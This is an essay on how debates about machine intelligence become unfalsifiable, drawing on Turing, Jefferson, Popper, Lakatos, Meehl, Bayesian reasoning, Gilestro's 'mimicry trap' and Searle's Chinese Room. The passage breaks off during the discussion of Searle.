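# Unfalsifiable positions in debates about artificial intelligence: judging machines by what they do or by how they do it

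## The dispute and its terms

Since the first electronic computers, people have argued about whether performing an intellectual task shows that a machine is intelligent. Suppose, for example, a critic says that no program will beat the best human chess players, because chess at that level takes thought. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, the critic might answer that the program only searched through enormous numbers of positions, and that searching is not thinking. Many people seem to have reasoned this way. Chess had long served as a proxy for thinking, but it suddenly counted for less in discussions of intelligence after the match, as Deni Ellis Béchard recounts in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025).

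The critic's answer may be a good one. The match may have shown that search alone is enough for chess, in which case chess was always a poor test. But the critic may also be unwilling to accept any result. A claim is unfalsifiable when its holder allows no possible observation to count against it, so the chess critic's position becomes unfalsifiable if the critic would give the same reply to every future success. Here, "retreat to mechanism" means the move from "it cannot do this" to "it does this, but not by the right process". Whether a retreat is fair depends on what the critic originally claimed, which is often less clear than it looks.

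### Behaviour, mechanism and criterion

A system's behaviour is whatever it outputs or does that an outside observer can record. Its mechanism is the internal process that produces this behaviour. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two simple programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP finds the answer for that time in a table of past observations. EQUATION calculates the distance with the Newtonian formula d = ½gt², where t is the time and g the acceleration due to gravity. The formula ignores air friction, so EQUATION gets only 76% of the answers right on one assessment, while LOOK-UP gets 83%.

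Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who agree on all of these facts but disagree about which program understands falling objects better. "Dr Benchmark" thinks that good performance is at least part of what understanding is, and so prefers LOOK-UP. "Dr Decode" thinks that performance is only indirect evidence of understanding, and prefers EQUATION because its formula, unlike the table, captures how distance depends on time.

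The two scientists lack a common criterion, a stated condition for crediting a system with intelligence, understanding or another ability. Real disputes lack one too. Researchers usually track progress with benchmarks, which Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe as quantitative tests made of standardised questions, each with a single correct response. Chen and colleagues observe that researchers often leave unclear whether they take a high score to be understanding or a sign of it. A score serves as a criterion only once someone has stated that reaching a certain level is sufficient, or at least necessary, for crediting a system with the ability.

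### How developers train a language model

Anyone who can read the code of LOOK-UP and EQUATION can find out how they work. The same is not true of large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar products, because of how developers make them.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of a common scheme that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model converts each token into a list of numbers, passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for every token that might come next. The results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, an automatic procedure compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next in a text, and shifts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over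 huge quantities of text, much of it from the internet. Developers then fine-tune the model, for instance on examples of instructions properly carried out or on human raters' preferences between outputs. For so-called reasoning models, they add training that rewards solving problems by producing intermediate text before the answer.

Engineers write the architecture and the training procedure but not the parameters, and nobody decides in advance what process the finished parameters will carry out. Every multiplication can be inspected, yet Keller and Eisenmann report that researchers still struggle to say what individual parameters are for or what procedure produced a given output. Alan Turing expected something similar, writing in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that the teacher of a learning machine "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

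Critics often point out that developers train these models merely to predict the next token, and conclude that the models only string symbols together according to how often they occur together. Keller and Eisenmann reply that a simple objective can give rise to complicated processes. Evolution selects for little more than survival and reproduction, yet it has produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. This comparison shows that a simple objective does not rule out a sophisticated mechanism, but not that any particular model has one. "It only predicts the next token" is a fair description of most of the training, but it leaves open how the model arrives at its predictions. A developer who claims that the model reasons, based on its answers alone, has not settled that question either.

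### Three claims that share the same words

"It does not really understand" can be a prediction about how a machine will behave, a hypothesis about how it works, or a claim about the concept of understanding, and speakers do not always say which they mean. LOOK-UP is simple enough to illustrate all three meanings.

Somebody who says that LOOK-UP does not understand falling objects may be predicting that it will have no answer when asked about a time missing from its table. This is easy to check. If LOOK-UP gave good answers for times it had never stored, the prediction would be false and the critic would have to withdraw it. The critic can reasonably ask where the test questions came from, because good answers for times already in the table would not count against the prediction.

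The same sentence may instead express a hypothesis about mechanism, that LOOK-UP retrieves stored observations and computes nothing. An investigator could look for evidence against this by reading the program, or by changing one stored entry and checking whether the matching answer changes with it. Correct answers alone do not refute the hypothesis, since a large enough table would also give them. Hypotheses of this kind are much harder to test for language models, but people do state them. For example, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) ties "conceptual understanding" to whether a model forms internal features that connect the different ways a single thing can appear. Researchers can look for such features and may not find them.

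Finally, the speaker may hold a conceptual thesis, a claim about what the word "understanding" means. On this view retrieving a stored answer is not understanding, however large the table and however accurate the answers. No run of the program can refute that, and neither can a look at its code, because the speaker already grants everything that an experiment might reveal. A conceptual thesis is still open to argument. An opponent can offer a case in which the definition gives a verdict that nobody accepts, or show that its defender does not apply it to people. (The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block built famous thought experiments to support theses of this sort.)

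Holding a conceptual thesis is legitimate, since evidence about mechanism does little to show whether a system understands until somebody defines understanding. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) says that a system understands a property of a target when it contains an adequate internal model of that property. The model must track real regularities, be tied to the target by stable principles and support reliable prediction. By that standard, he finds that present deep learning systems often do understand, although they generally fall short of an ideal of scientific understanding. Somebody whose definition also requires conscious experience could accept all of his evidence and still deny that these systems understand. Chen and colleagues treat conscious experience as a possible extra requirement, along with requirements about how a system acquired its abilities.

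The problem arises when a speaker switches from one claim to another without saying so. Suppose a critic predicts that a machine will fail at something. The machine succeeds, and the critic then says the real point was about mechanism. Researchers find the kind of mechanism the critic asked for, and the critic then says the real point was about the meaning of the disputed word. Each of these claims may deserve consideration, but the prediction was still wrong, and a critic who never admits this gives the impression of having been right all along.

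### Jefferson's sonnet and Turing's reply

The dispute was already under way in June 1949, when Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, gave the Lister Oration at the Royal College of Surgeons of England. The *British Medical Journal* printed it as *The mind of mechanical man*. In a passage that Turing quoted, Jefferson refused to agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine had written a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and not by a chance arrangement of symbols. The machine would also have to know that it had written it. Jefferson added that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused, and not merely signal such feelings artificially, which he called "an easy contrivance".

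Jefferson set out his demand before any machine had written a sonnet, so it would be unfair to accuse him of changing his standard to exclude one. But he required the machine to write the sonnet because of emotions it felt, which is hard to test. A reader can judge the sonnet, which is behaviour, but Jefferson named no observation that would establish that felt emotion caused it.

Turing had proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?", which he thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion", with the question of how well a machine could do in an imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a human and tries to tell which is which. Turing saw that Jefferson was in effect denying that any such test was valid, and he gave two replies.

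One of Turing's objections to Jefferson's argument was that it applies to people as well as machines. If the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, then the only way to be sure that a man thinks is to be that man. This is solipsism, the view that one can be certain only of one's own mind. In practice, people follow what Turing called the "polite convention that everyone thinks", and he expected most supporters of Jefferson's argument to give up the argument rather than become solipsists.

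Turing's other reply was that examiners already use a viva voce, an oral examination, to tell whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagined a machine that had written a sonnet comparing somebody to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it would not scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine says that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner brings up Mr Pickwick and Christmas, and the machine replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call this an "easy contrivance". He took the phrase to refer to tricks such as a recording of someone reading a sonnet, with a switch to turn it on.

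The viva is the stronger of the two replies, at least against Jefferson's complaint that the machine merely plays back something stored. That complaint is a hypothesis about mechanism, and sustained questioning can help test it, because a recording could not answer unexpected questions like the one about Mr Pickwick. The viva is much less effective against the demand for felt emotion, and Turing did not claim otherwise. He accepted that there was a mystery about consciousness, and said only that people need not solve it before asking how well a machine could play the game.

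The charge of solipsism is also weaker than it looks, because people who credit each other with minds rely on more than conversation. They also share a kind of body, a kind of brain and a way of growing up. One can therefore reject solipsism without crediting a mind to a machine that talks well. *Can Machines Think*, an article in the journal *Philosophy* that cites Jefferson's address, repeats an example from Locke and Descartes in which we meet a parrot that talks and argues like a man, yet are still reluctant to say that it consciously thinks. Many people would probably react that way. But a critic who relies on a likeness between human beings still has to say which likeness matters and how one would find out whether a machine has it.

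### "Rather base"

Turing also dealt with what he called "arguments from various disabilities". A critic making such an argument grants that machines can do everything mentioned so far, but says that no one will ever make one do X. Turing's examples of X included being kind, having a sense of humour, learning from experience, using words properly, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new. He remarked that critics usually offered no support for these claims. He thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for any other. Many of these limits came from small storage capacity, and he saw no reason to expect them to last.

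Some items on the list are ordinary predictions that can be tested, such as whether a machine can learn from experience. Turing suspected, however, that many critics would not accept a success. If someone showed that a machine could do one of these things and described the method it might use, he wrote, it would not make much of an impression, because people think that the method, "whatever it may be, for it must be mechanical", is "really rather base". A critic who objected only to a particular method could be satisfied by a different one, but these critics reject any method a machine could use before hearing what it is.

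Turing published an example of a retreat to mechanism in 1950, when he answered the objection that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him very often, but predicted that this would not silence the critic, who would attribute the surprise to a creative mental act on Turing's part and give the machine no credit. Turing noted that the critic would then have moved from surprise back to Jefferson's complaint that machines are not conscious.

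Jefferson himself seems to have held a view of this general kind. Notes of a discussion at Manchester, *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, record that he would admit the respiratory system to be mechanical, "but not 'Mind'". He and Turing took the subject up again on BBC radio in January 1952, with the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, in a programme called *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*

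The attitude persists in a much more recent article, *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, which says of AI systems, "They do not think; they compute." The article suggests that we would regard a program's output differently if it obviously came from a mechanism, such as the all-mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century. We probably would, but Turing had used Babbage's machine to support the opposite conclusion. He argued that because it could in principle run the same computations as an electronic computer, the use of electricity could not be what mattered. Clockwork looks less impressive than a chip, but this is a fact about the onlooker and doesn't count against either machine without further argument.

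### The AI effect

Pamela McCorduck also noticed the pattern in her history of the field, *Machines Who Think*. She wrote that every time somebody worked out how to make a computer do something, such as play good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". The computer scientist Larry Tesler had made a similar remark around 1970. People usually quote it as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", but according to *CV*, a page on Tesler's website, he said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The popular version is a joke about a research field, while Tesler was talking about people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, and who must therefore say that anything a machine or an animal can do is not intelligence. He added that others had since named this the "AI effect".

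In its neutral sense, the AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it. Some writers use definitions that assume more. Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, defines it as a denial of AI's intelligence "even when it exhibits intelligent behaviour", which assumes what the critics dispute. He also holds that the denial always comes after a machine succeeds. It often does, but Jefferson's came before. The tendency is not always a mistake, because people sometimes learn from a machine's success that a task takes less intelligence than they had thought.

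Enthusiasts can go wrong in the same ways. Krašovec pairs the AI effect with the ELIZA effect, named after a 1966 program that held simple psychotherapeutic conversations. Users became attached to the program and credited it with feelings and awareness, although it worked from a few crude preprogrammed responses. Enthusiasts can also change standards after the fact. Someone who names a test, watches a system fail it and only then decides the test is unfair to machines makes the chess critic's mistake in reverse, as does someone who counts every success as understanding and blames every failure on a badly worded question. Turing's own test gives enthusiasts some support, since he conceded that a machine might think very differently from a man and so do badly at the game. Failing would therefore not count against the machine, though passing would count in its favour.

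The meanings of words can also shift in the machines' favour. Turing expected that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". If they did so only because they had begun to use the word more loosely, that would not be evidence about the machines. Sometimes money depends on the wording. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and under its agreement with Microsoft, some of Microsoft's rights last until OpenAI declares that it has achieved this. Scientific American reports that the two companies revised the agreement in October 2025 so that an independent panel of experts must verify any such declaration. A company with a stake in the answer should not be the only judge of whether it has met its own definition.

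The same questions therefore apply to critics and enthusiasts: what they said before the result came in, what they would have accepted as evidence that they were wrong, and whether they would hold a human to the standard they now propose.

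## When a changed criterion is legitimate

A critic who decides that a test was bad after a machine passes it is acting much as scientists do when an experiment contradicts their theory. Scientists rarely drop the theory at once. They may blame the instrument or the sample, or they may revise the theory. Philosophers of science have long argued about which of these responses are acceptable, and their answers apply fairly well to criteria for intelligence.

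A change of criterion is principled if it has support apart from the result that prompted it and yields a new claim that could turn out to be false. It is ad hoc if its only effect is to protect an existing claim from a result that would count against it. The two kinds of change can look the same when a machine has just passed a test.

### Popper's rule and Duhem's problem

Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsifiability famous, thought that a good theory makes risky predictions. One of his examples was Einstein's theory of gravity, which predicted that starlight would bend and was tested in 1919. The blog post *Heads I win, tails you lose?* quotes Popper's point that finding no bending would have refuted Einstein, and that everybody before Einstein would have expected to find none. He contrasted this with psychological theories whose supporters could describe almost any human behaviour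 as a confirmation.

Popper knew that a determined defender can always escape refutation. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1968) explains that Popper forbade what he called "conventionalist stratagems", in which the defender removes a contradiction by reinterpreting the theory in a way that reduces its content. For example, a defender might say that all bodies obey Newton's laws except for seventeen anomalous ones. Similarly, a critic may change "no machine can reason" to "no machine can truly reason" without saying what "truly" rules out. To prevent such moves, Popper wanted people to specify in advance what would make them give up their position. He thought that Marxists and Freudians refused to do this, which he considered intellectually dishonest.

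This remedy has a problem, because a failed prediction never shows which assumption was wrong. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine argument, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. Lakatos illustrates it with astronomers who use a radio telescope to track satellites around a distant radio star. The positions they record contradict their theory of gravity. But they calculated those positions using a theory of radio optics that they were not trying to test. The observations show that the two theories cannot both be right, and the astronomers still have to decide which to give up.

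Tests of machines have the same structure. Suppose a critic believes that a machine has no general ability to reason, and that nothing can pass a certain test without one. Together these beliefs imply that the machine will fail. If it passes, the critic has to give up one of them, but logic doesn't determine which. Giving up the belief about the test is a retreat to mechanism. Enthusiasts have the same choice. If they believe that a model understands arithmetic, and that anything that understands arithmetic would get a certain sum right, they can give up either belief when the model gets the sum wrong.

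According to Rubin (2025), Popper relied on logical refutations, while Lakatos dealt with causal theories and conceded that they are not logically refutable. Hypotheses about mechanism are causal theories, so it is too much to ask a critic for a single observation that would conclusively refute "it only uses shortcuts".

### Progressive and degenerating changes

Lakatos proposed judging a series of changes instead of a single response. In his account, scientists protect the central claims of a research programme, its "hard core", by adjusting a "protective belt" of other assumptions. He called the series progressive if each new version rules out more possible observations than the last and the new predictions at least occasionally come true, and degenerating otherwise.

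Lakatos imagines a planet that strays slightly from the path Newton's theory predicts. A Newtonian keeps the theory, proposes that an unknown small planet is disturbing the first one, calculates where it should be and asks for a bigger telescope. When the telescope finds nothing, the Newtonian proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the planet, calculates the cloud's location and sends a satellite. If the satellite also finds nothing, the Newtonian may blame its instruments. The Newtonian never gives up the core theory, but astronomers can use every excuse to work out where to look next. *Summits and Goalposts*, an essay that applies Lakatos's ideas to debates about AI, cites a real case. Astronomers explained the irregular orbit of Uranus by an unseen planet and worked out its position, and Johann Galle then found Neptune there. The essay contrasts them with Ptolemaic astronomers, who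 kept adding small circles to their planetary orbits to fit past data without predicting anything new.

Another of Lakatos's cases is closer to disputes about intelligence because it involved changing the meaning of a word. In 1815 William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Many measurements contradicted him, including one of 35.5 for chlorine. Prout's supporters replied that the samples must be impure and worked on better methods of purification. In 1860 the chemist Jean Stas concluded that Prout's idea had no foundation. Decades later, Ernest Rutherford's school found that two pure elements can behave identically in every chemical reaction and yet be separable by physical means. Ordinary chlorine was a mixture of this kind, which is why chemical purification had failed to separate it.

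The physicists had stretched the concept of a "pure element", and Lakatos counts this as progress. The new concept implied that physical methods would separate what chemical methods could not, and this prediction could have turned out to be false. A critic who redefines "reasoning" after a machine succeeds may also be making a legitimate change, depending on what the new definition leads people to expect that the old one did not.

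Lakatos's standard works best in hindsight. For much of the nineteenth century, Prout's supporters must have seemed to be making excuses. Lakatos accepted this weakness and deliberately left room for stubbornness, but this means a critic or an enthusiast can always ask for more time.

### When a theory has earned a defence

The psychologist Paul Meehl addressed this problem in 1990. *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025), a set of reading notes that takes its title from his paper, quotes his argument at length. Meehl wrote out what a test really tests:

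(T + At + Ai + Cp + Cn) → (if O1, then O2)

T is the theory, At stands for supporting theories, Ai for assumptions about the instruments, Cp for the assumption that nothing else is interfering, and Cn for the claim that the experimenters did what they reported. If all of these hold, then whoever observes O1 should also observe O2. If O1 appears without O2, at least one of these is false.

Suppose T is "this model has no general procedure for algebra", O1 is the model sitting an algebra exam, and O2 is the model failing it. At might be the assumption that nobody can pass such an exam without a general procedure, and Ai the assumption that the marking is reliable. Cp includes the assumption that there was no contamination, meaning that the model's training data didn't contain the test questions or near copies of them. If the model passes, a critic who says "the questions leaked" is rejecting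 Cp, and one who says "algebra exams turn out to need less than we thought" is rejecting At. Both claims can be checked.

Meehl thought that such a defence is worth the trouble only if the theory already has "money in the bank", meaning an impressive record of correct predictions that would be "damn strange coincidences" if the theory were false. Predicting that it will rain at some point next April adds almost nothing to that record. Correctly predicting the five days on which it will rain adds a good deal, and predicting the amount on each day adds more. Near misses also count if the prediction was precise enough. According to the notes, Meehl also thought that a good repair should grow out of the theory's own ideas and lead to new predictions that pass new tests. He warned against "gerrymandering", in which a scientist brings in a new factor to explain away one awkward case and ignores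 it in all the others.

By this standard, a critic who predicted only that language models would make mistakes has gained very little credibility, since everyone expected mistakes. A critic who correctly predicted that a model would solve a well-known puzzle and then fail once somebody changed an irrelevant detail has gained more, and deserves a hearing when blaming the next test. Enthusiasts gain credibility in the same way, and they gain very little from the safe prediction that models will get better.

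### Evidence has to be able to count both ways

Probability theory provides a stricter check. Let H be the hypothesis that a system uses a general procedure for some kind of problem. If H is false, the system can pass only by luck or by a shortcut, which is a way of passing without using the ability the test was designed to measure. Suppose a critic gives H a probability of 0.2 before the test, and thinks the system would pass with probability 0.9 if H is true and 0.1 if H is false.

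The probability that the system has the procedure and passes is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The probability that it lacks the procedure and passes anyway is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. A pass therefore has a total probability of 0.26, and it raises the probability of H to 0.18 / 0.26, or 0.69. A failure lowers the probability of H to 0.02 / 0.74, or 0.03.

Before the test, the critic expects to end up at 0.69 with probability 0.26 and at 0.03 with probability 0.74. The weighted average of these is 0.2, apart from rounding, which is where the critic started. This holds whatever numbers one chooses and is called conservation of expected evidence. If one result would lower the probability of H, the other must raise it. Nobody can consistently hold that a failure would have counted against the machine and that a pass is no evidence either way. The two effects can differ in size, though. If everyone expects a pass,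 a pass will raise the probability of H only slightly, while a failure will lower it a lot.

Now suppose the system passes, and the critic decides that the test was easier to pass without a general procedure than it looked. The critic raises the probability that a system without the procedure would pass from 0.1 to 0.8. The pass then raises the probability of H only from 0.2 to 0.22. But the revision also makes a failure weaker evidence against H, because a system without the procedure would now fail only 20% of the time. A failure would have lowered the probability of H to 0.11 instead of 0.03.

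| Critic's estimate of the chance of passing without a general procedure | H after a pass | H after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 when the system passes, 0.1 when it fails | 0.22 | 0.03 |

A critic who behaves as in the bottom row is inconsistent. This critic starts at 0.2 but knows, before anyone runs the test, to expect to end up at about 0.08 on average, given the original estimate of a 0.26 probability of a pass.

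The revision also affects earlier results. Suppose the critic had arrived at 0.2 partly because the same system once failed a similar test with different questions. Under the old estimate, one such failure lowers the probability of H from 0.69 to 0.2. Under the new estimate, it would lower it only to 0.53, and the later pass would then raise it to 0.56. The critic is free to call the test a poor one, but by these figures it is then more likely than not that the system has a general procedure.

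None of this shows whether 0.8 is the right figure, but people can investigate that by giving the test to systems that certainly lack a general procedure. If a crude program that only matches keywords passes most of the time, the critic was right to revise. The arithmetic also shows that a position is unfalsifiable when its holder either starts with a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise, or says that every possible result is as likely without the ability as with it.

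### Four questions to ask about a changed criterion

These arguments suggest four questions to ask whenever someone changes a criterion after a result.

1. Did the person state the condition about mechanism before the result was known?
2. Is there independent evidence that the system used a shortcut?
3. Does the new criterion predict something that could fail to happen?
4. Does the person apply it equally to humans and to the machine's earlier failures?

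The question about timing comes from Popper. A critic who states the condition before the result is known, whether in print or in a wager, cannot have shaped it to fit that result. A condition stated afterward may still be correct, since a test can have a flaw that nobody noticed until a machine exploited it, but the other three questions then matter more.

When a machine passes a test that a critic expected it to fail, the critic was wrong about either the machine or the test, but the pass doesn't show which. This is Duhem's problem, and it means that a critic who blames the test needs evidence other than the pass itself. Copies of the questions in the training data would count, and so would a crude program that gets the same score.

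The question about prediction comes from Lakatos. In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro describes a bumblebee study that shows how a sceptical answer can be useful. The bees had watched a demonstrator roll a ball to a target for a sugar reward. A sceptic could say that they merely copy what they see, which implies that a bee will choose the ball it saw moving. When the experimenters tested the bees without the demonstrator, the bees rolled the closest ball instead of the more distant one they had seen moved. The sceptic's hypothesis was a good one because it led to a prediction that the experiment could test and show to be wrong.

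A changed criterion should apply equally to people and machines. Gilestro cites a 2025 experiment in which Loru and colleagues compared six language models with non-experts at judging the credibility of news sources. The models agreed with expert ratings 85–97% of the time, while the people performed at chance. According to Gilestro, the experimenters nonetheless called the models' success an illusion of knowledge because the models relied on word associations, and described the people as using different and less consistent indicators. If relying on word associations disqualifies a model's correct answers, it should also disqualify a person's. Equal treatment can still involve different tests. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, whereas models may misunderstand them in other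 ways.

### The charge that the critics are unfalsifiable

Gilestro argues that many critics of AI fail questions like these. He describes a "mimicry trap" with three parts: a prior commitment that some kind of entity cannot have an ability, behaviour that would count as evidence of the ability in anyone else, and a way of reinterpreting the behaviour that preserves the commitment. He grants that each part can be legitimate on its own, but together they form a trap when no possible evidence could change the commitment.

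Gilestro's main historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston whose accomplished poems embarrassed those who justified slavery by claiming that Africans were intellectually inferior. Eighteen prominent Bostonians examined her and attested that she had written them. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had "produced a Phillis Wheatley" but "could not produce a poet". Gilestro concludes that no poem could have changed Jefferson's mind. He stresses that he is comparing only the form of the argument, and that the wrongs done to enslaved people have no counterpart in debates about language models.

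He asks critics of AI at what point they would concede that models are no longer mimicking, if the models kept improving for years, on new problems as well as familiar ones, until they matched or exceeded human experts. An acceptable answer must describe a test that somebody could run, set a standard that would also apply to a human or an animal, and be given before the evidence comes in. He also argues from simplicity that if "real" understanding is a hidden property that makes no difference to anything a system does or to anything inside it, then no evidence bears on whether a system has it, and positing it explains nothing.

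*Language Models Model Language* (2025) makes a related complaint about linguists who say that language models lack "deep structure" or "grounded meaning". The paper argues that these requirements come from the linguists' own theories and that applying them gets in the way of useful analysis. But it then endorses the view that language is the totality of texts, with frequency as its organising principle. A linguist could fairly reply that this definition also decides the question in advance, because a system trained to reproduce the patterns of a vast number of texts could hardly fail to model language in that sense.

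Gilestro's own charge holds up better, because he says what would make him withdraw it. He reconstructs the philosopher Luciano Floridi's argument as saying that intelligence requires processing meanings, and that language models process only the formal structure of text, so they lack intelligence. Gilestro calls this a tautology, because once somebody accepts the premises, nothing a model does can affect the conclusion. The same is true of every valid argument, so the charge depends on whether any observation could count against the premise that models process only form. Gilestro says that Floridi never specifies one, and that he would drop the charge if Floridi or a defender did.

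Gilestro also reports that Floridi supported the verdict in his 2023 paper by citing the models' brittleness, their mistakes in simple mathematics and their inability to pass the Turing test. These claims were testable, so if later models overcame some of these failings and the verdict stayed the same, Floridi should explain why. But that is a different fault from holding a position that was never open to evidence, and he could correct it by admitting which predictions failed.

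Another problem with asking "what would change your mind?" and treating a bad answer as conclusive, as Gilestro does, is that Lakatos's Newtonian would fail this test. No single failure to find a predicted planet or dust cloud would have persuaded the Newtonian to abandon the theory, yet the programme was excellent science. The Newtonian deserved patience because the theory had an impressive record and each repair led to new predictions. A critic of AI who cannot name a decisive observation may still be doing useful work if the criticism keeps producing tests that models could pass.

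An accusation of shifting standards also applies only to particular people who can be shown to have held the earlier standard. If one critic said in 1990 that chess requires intelligence, and another says today that intelligence requires a body, neither has changed their standard. Gilestro acknowledges that many philosophers denied that the Turing test was sufficient long before any machine passed a version of it. Writers who accuse "the critics" often don't show that the same people held both standards.

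Gilestro has narrowed his charge. The abstract of an earlier version of his paper presents complaints about "sophisticated pattern-matching without real understanding" as the same move Jefferson made. In the revised version, he claims only that one recurring form of scepticism is defective. He lists seven stronger sceptical positions, including that a model's words have no causal connection to the world, that a model has no goals of its own, and that benchmarks reward skill at taking tests. He considers some of these open empirical questions and others outside the scope of his argument.

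### What a passed test can teach

The best defense of changing a criterion is that people are often wrong about what a task requires and may find this out only when a machine performs it. For example, the Winograd schemas, short puzzles about which noun a pronoun refers to, proved easier to solve without common sense than their designers had hoped.

*Summits and Goalposts* adds that a near miss can reveal a criterion people already held without noticing. A student who had made friends online, entirely through text, was discussing whether an AI companion could be a friend in the same sense. The student realised that online friends assume they would meet if one of them were travelling nearby, and would feel hurt if the other did not get in touch. Nobody had stated this condition because every earlier candidate for friendship had satisfied it. Adding it after the arrival of AI companions may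 therefore be an honest discovery, even though it looks like moving the goalposts. The student could support it by pointing to how people already behave towards their human friends, which is evidence independent of AI.

Research on benchmarks supports this reply more generally. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that models now exceed average human accuracy on many benchmarks, and asks how anyone could justify moving from such scores to a claim about "mathematical reasoning abilities". *Line Goes Up?* (2025) goes further, arguing that benchmark scores are highly unsuitable as a measure of competence across a range of tasks. If that is correct, a critic has good reason to be unimpressed by a record score, and had equally good reason before the score came in.

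By the same criticism, someone who thinks that benchmarks don't measure reasoning cannot also cite a poor benchmark result as proof that a model doesn't reason. In the worked example, a failure on an unreliable test still counted as evidence, but it lowered H only to 0.11 instead of 0.03.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) gives a different reason for doubt. It says that many established benchmarks do not measure what they are said to measure, and it recommends scepticism about "human-like" reasoning partly because the people who promote such claims profit from them. A financial interest is a good reason to check a claim, but it is not evidence that a model used a shortcut, because the same interest would exist if the model really did reason.

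The reply therefore defends critics who can say what was wrong with the test and who accept what that flaw implies about its earlier results, but not those who decide after each success that the test must have been poor simply because a machine passed it. Their accusers make a similar mistake if they treat every revised criterion as another evasion, because this leaves critics no way to learn from a result and makes the charge of unfalsifiability itself unfalsifiable.

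### An enthusiast explains away a failure

Early language models often answered two when asked how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry". Many people took this as proof that the models understood nothing. Gilestro disagrees, and attributes the mistake at least partly to the way models process text as tokens, without direct access to individual letters. He compares the mistake to the human inability to multiply 347 by 892 instantly, which nobody regards as a sign that humans lack intelligence.

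The explanation is weak on timing because Gilestro offers it for a mistake that was already famous. An enthusiast who had previously cited skill with words as evidence of understanding would need to explain why spelling is an exception.

The independent evidence is much better. Engineers chose to feed models fragments of words for reasons unrelated to the strawberry question, and anyone can check how a given model splits a word. This shows that the obstacle exists, but not that it caused the wrong answer.

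The explanation can also be tested. If it is right, a model should count letters more accurately when spaces separate them, because each letter is then its own token. It should also have less trouble counting words in a list than letters in a word. If a model still miscounted under these conditions, tokens would be a poor excuse, and the enthusiast should admit it.

Equal treatment requires more of the enthusiast than comparing a model's failure to count letters with a person's failure to multiply 347 by 892 instantly. A person can usually do the multiplication with pencil and paper, so the fair comparison is with a model that has room to write the word out letter by letter. And if the enthusiast dismisses a model's failure to count letters as weak evidence about its understanding, they must also treat a later model's success as weak evidence.

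## Thought experiments in which the behaviour is right and the mechanism is wrong

A critic who says that a machine passed a test by a shortcut should be able to explain how something without the ability could pass. In 1980 and 1981, two philosophers described extreme cases of this. Each imagined a system whose conversation is faultless, explained how it works inside, and concluded that it lacks understanding or intelligence. Both set a condition about mechanism at a time when no machine could keep up a sensible conversation for long, so nobody can fairly accuse either of moving the goalposts after a machine had passed a conversational test.

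### Searle's Chinese Room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (John Searle, 1980) discusses programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger say no, although the story never mentions this. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained information about what usually happens in restaurants. Searle objected to what he called "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands the story and that the program explains how people understand it. He had no objection to using such programs as tools for studying the mind.

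To test this claim, he imagined carrying out the program himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching it to the first. A third batch comes with more rules for choosing which Chinese symbols to hand back. The rules identify the symbols only by shape. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch "a script", the second "a story" and the third "questions". They call the symbols he hands back "answers" and the rules "the program".

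He eventually gets so good at this that nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native speaker. He also answers English questions about English stories, and those answers look just as good from outside, but he understands only the English stories. Since he has done everything that a computer does when it runs the program, Searle concludes that the computer doesn't understand the stories either. He says it lacks intentionality, the feature of a mental state that makes it about something. He knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, but to him the Chinese symbols don't refer to anything.

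Searle had tried the example on researchers in artificial intelligence, and he answered their objections in the same article. According to the systems reply, the man is only part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, outside the room. He would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese.

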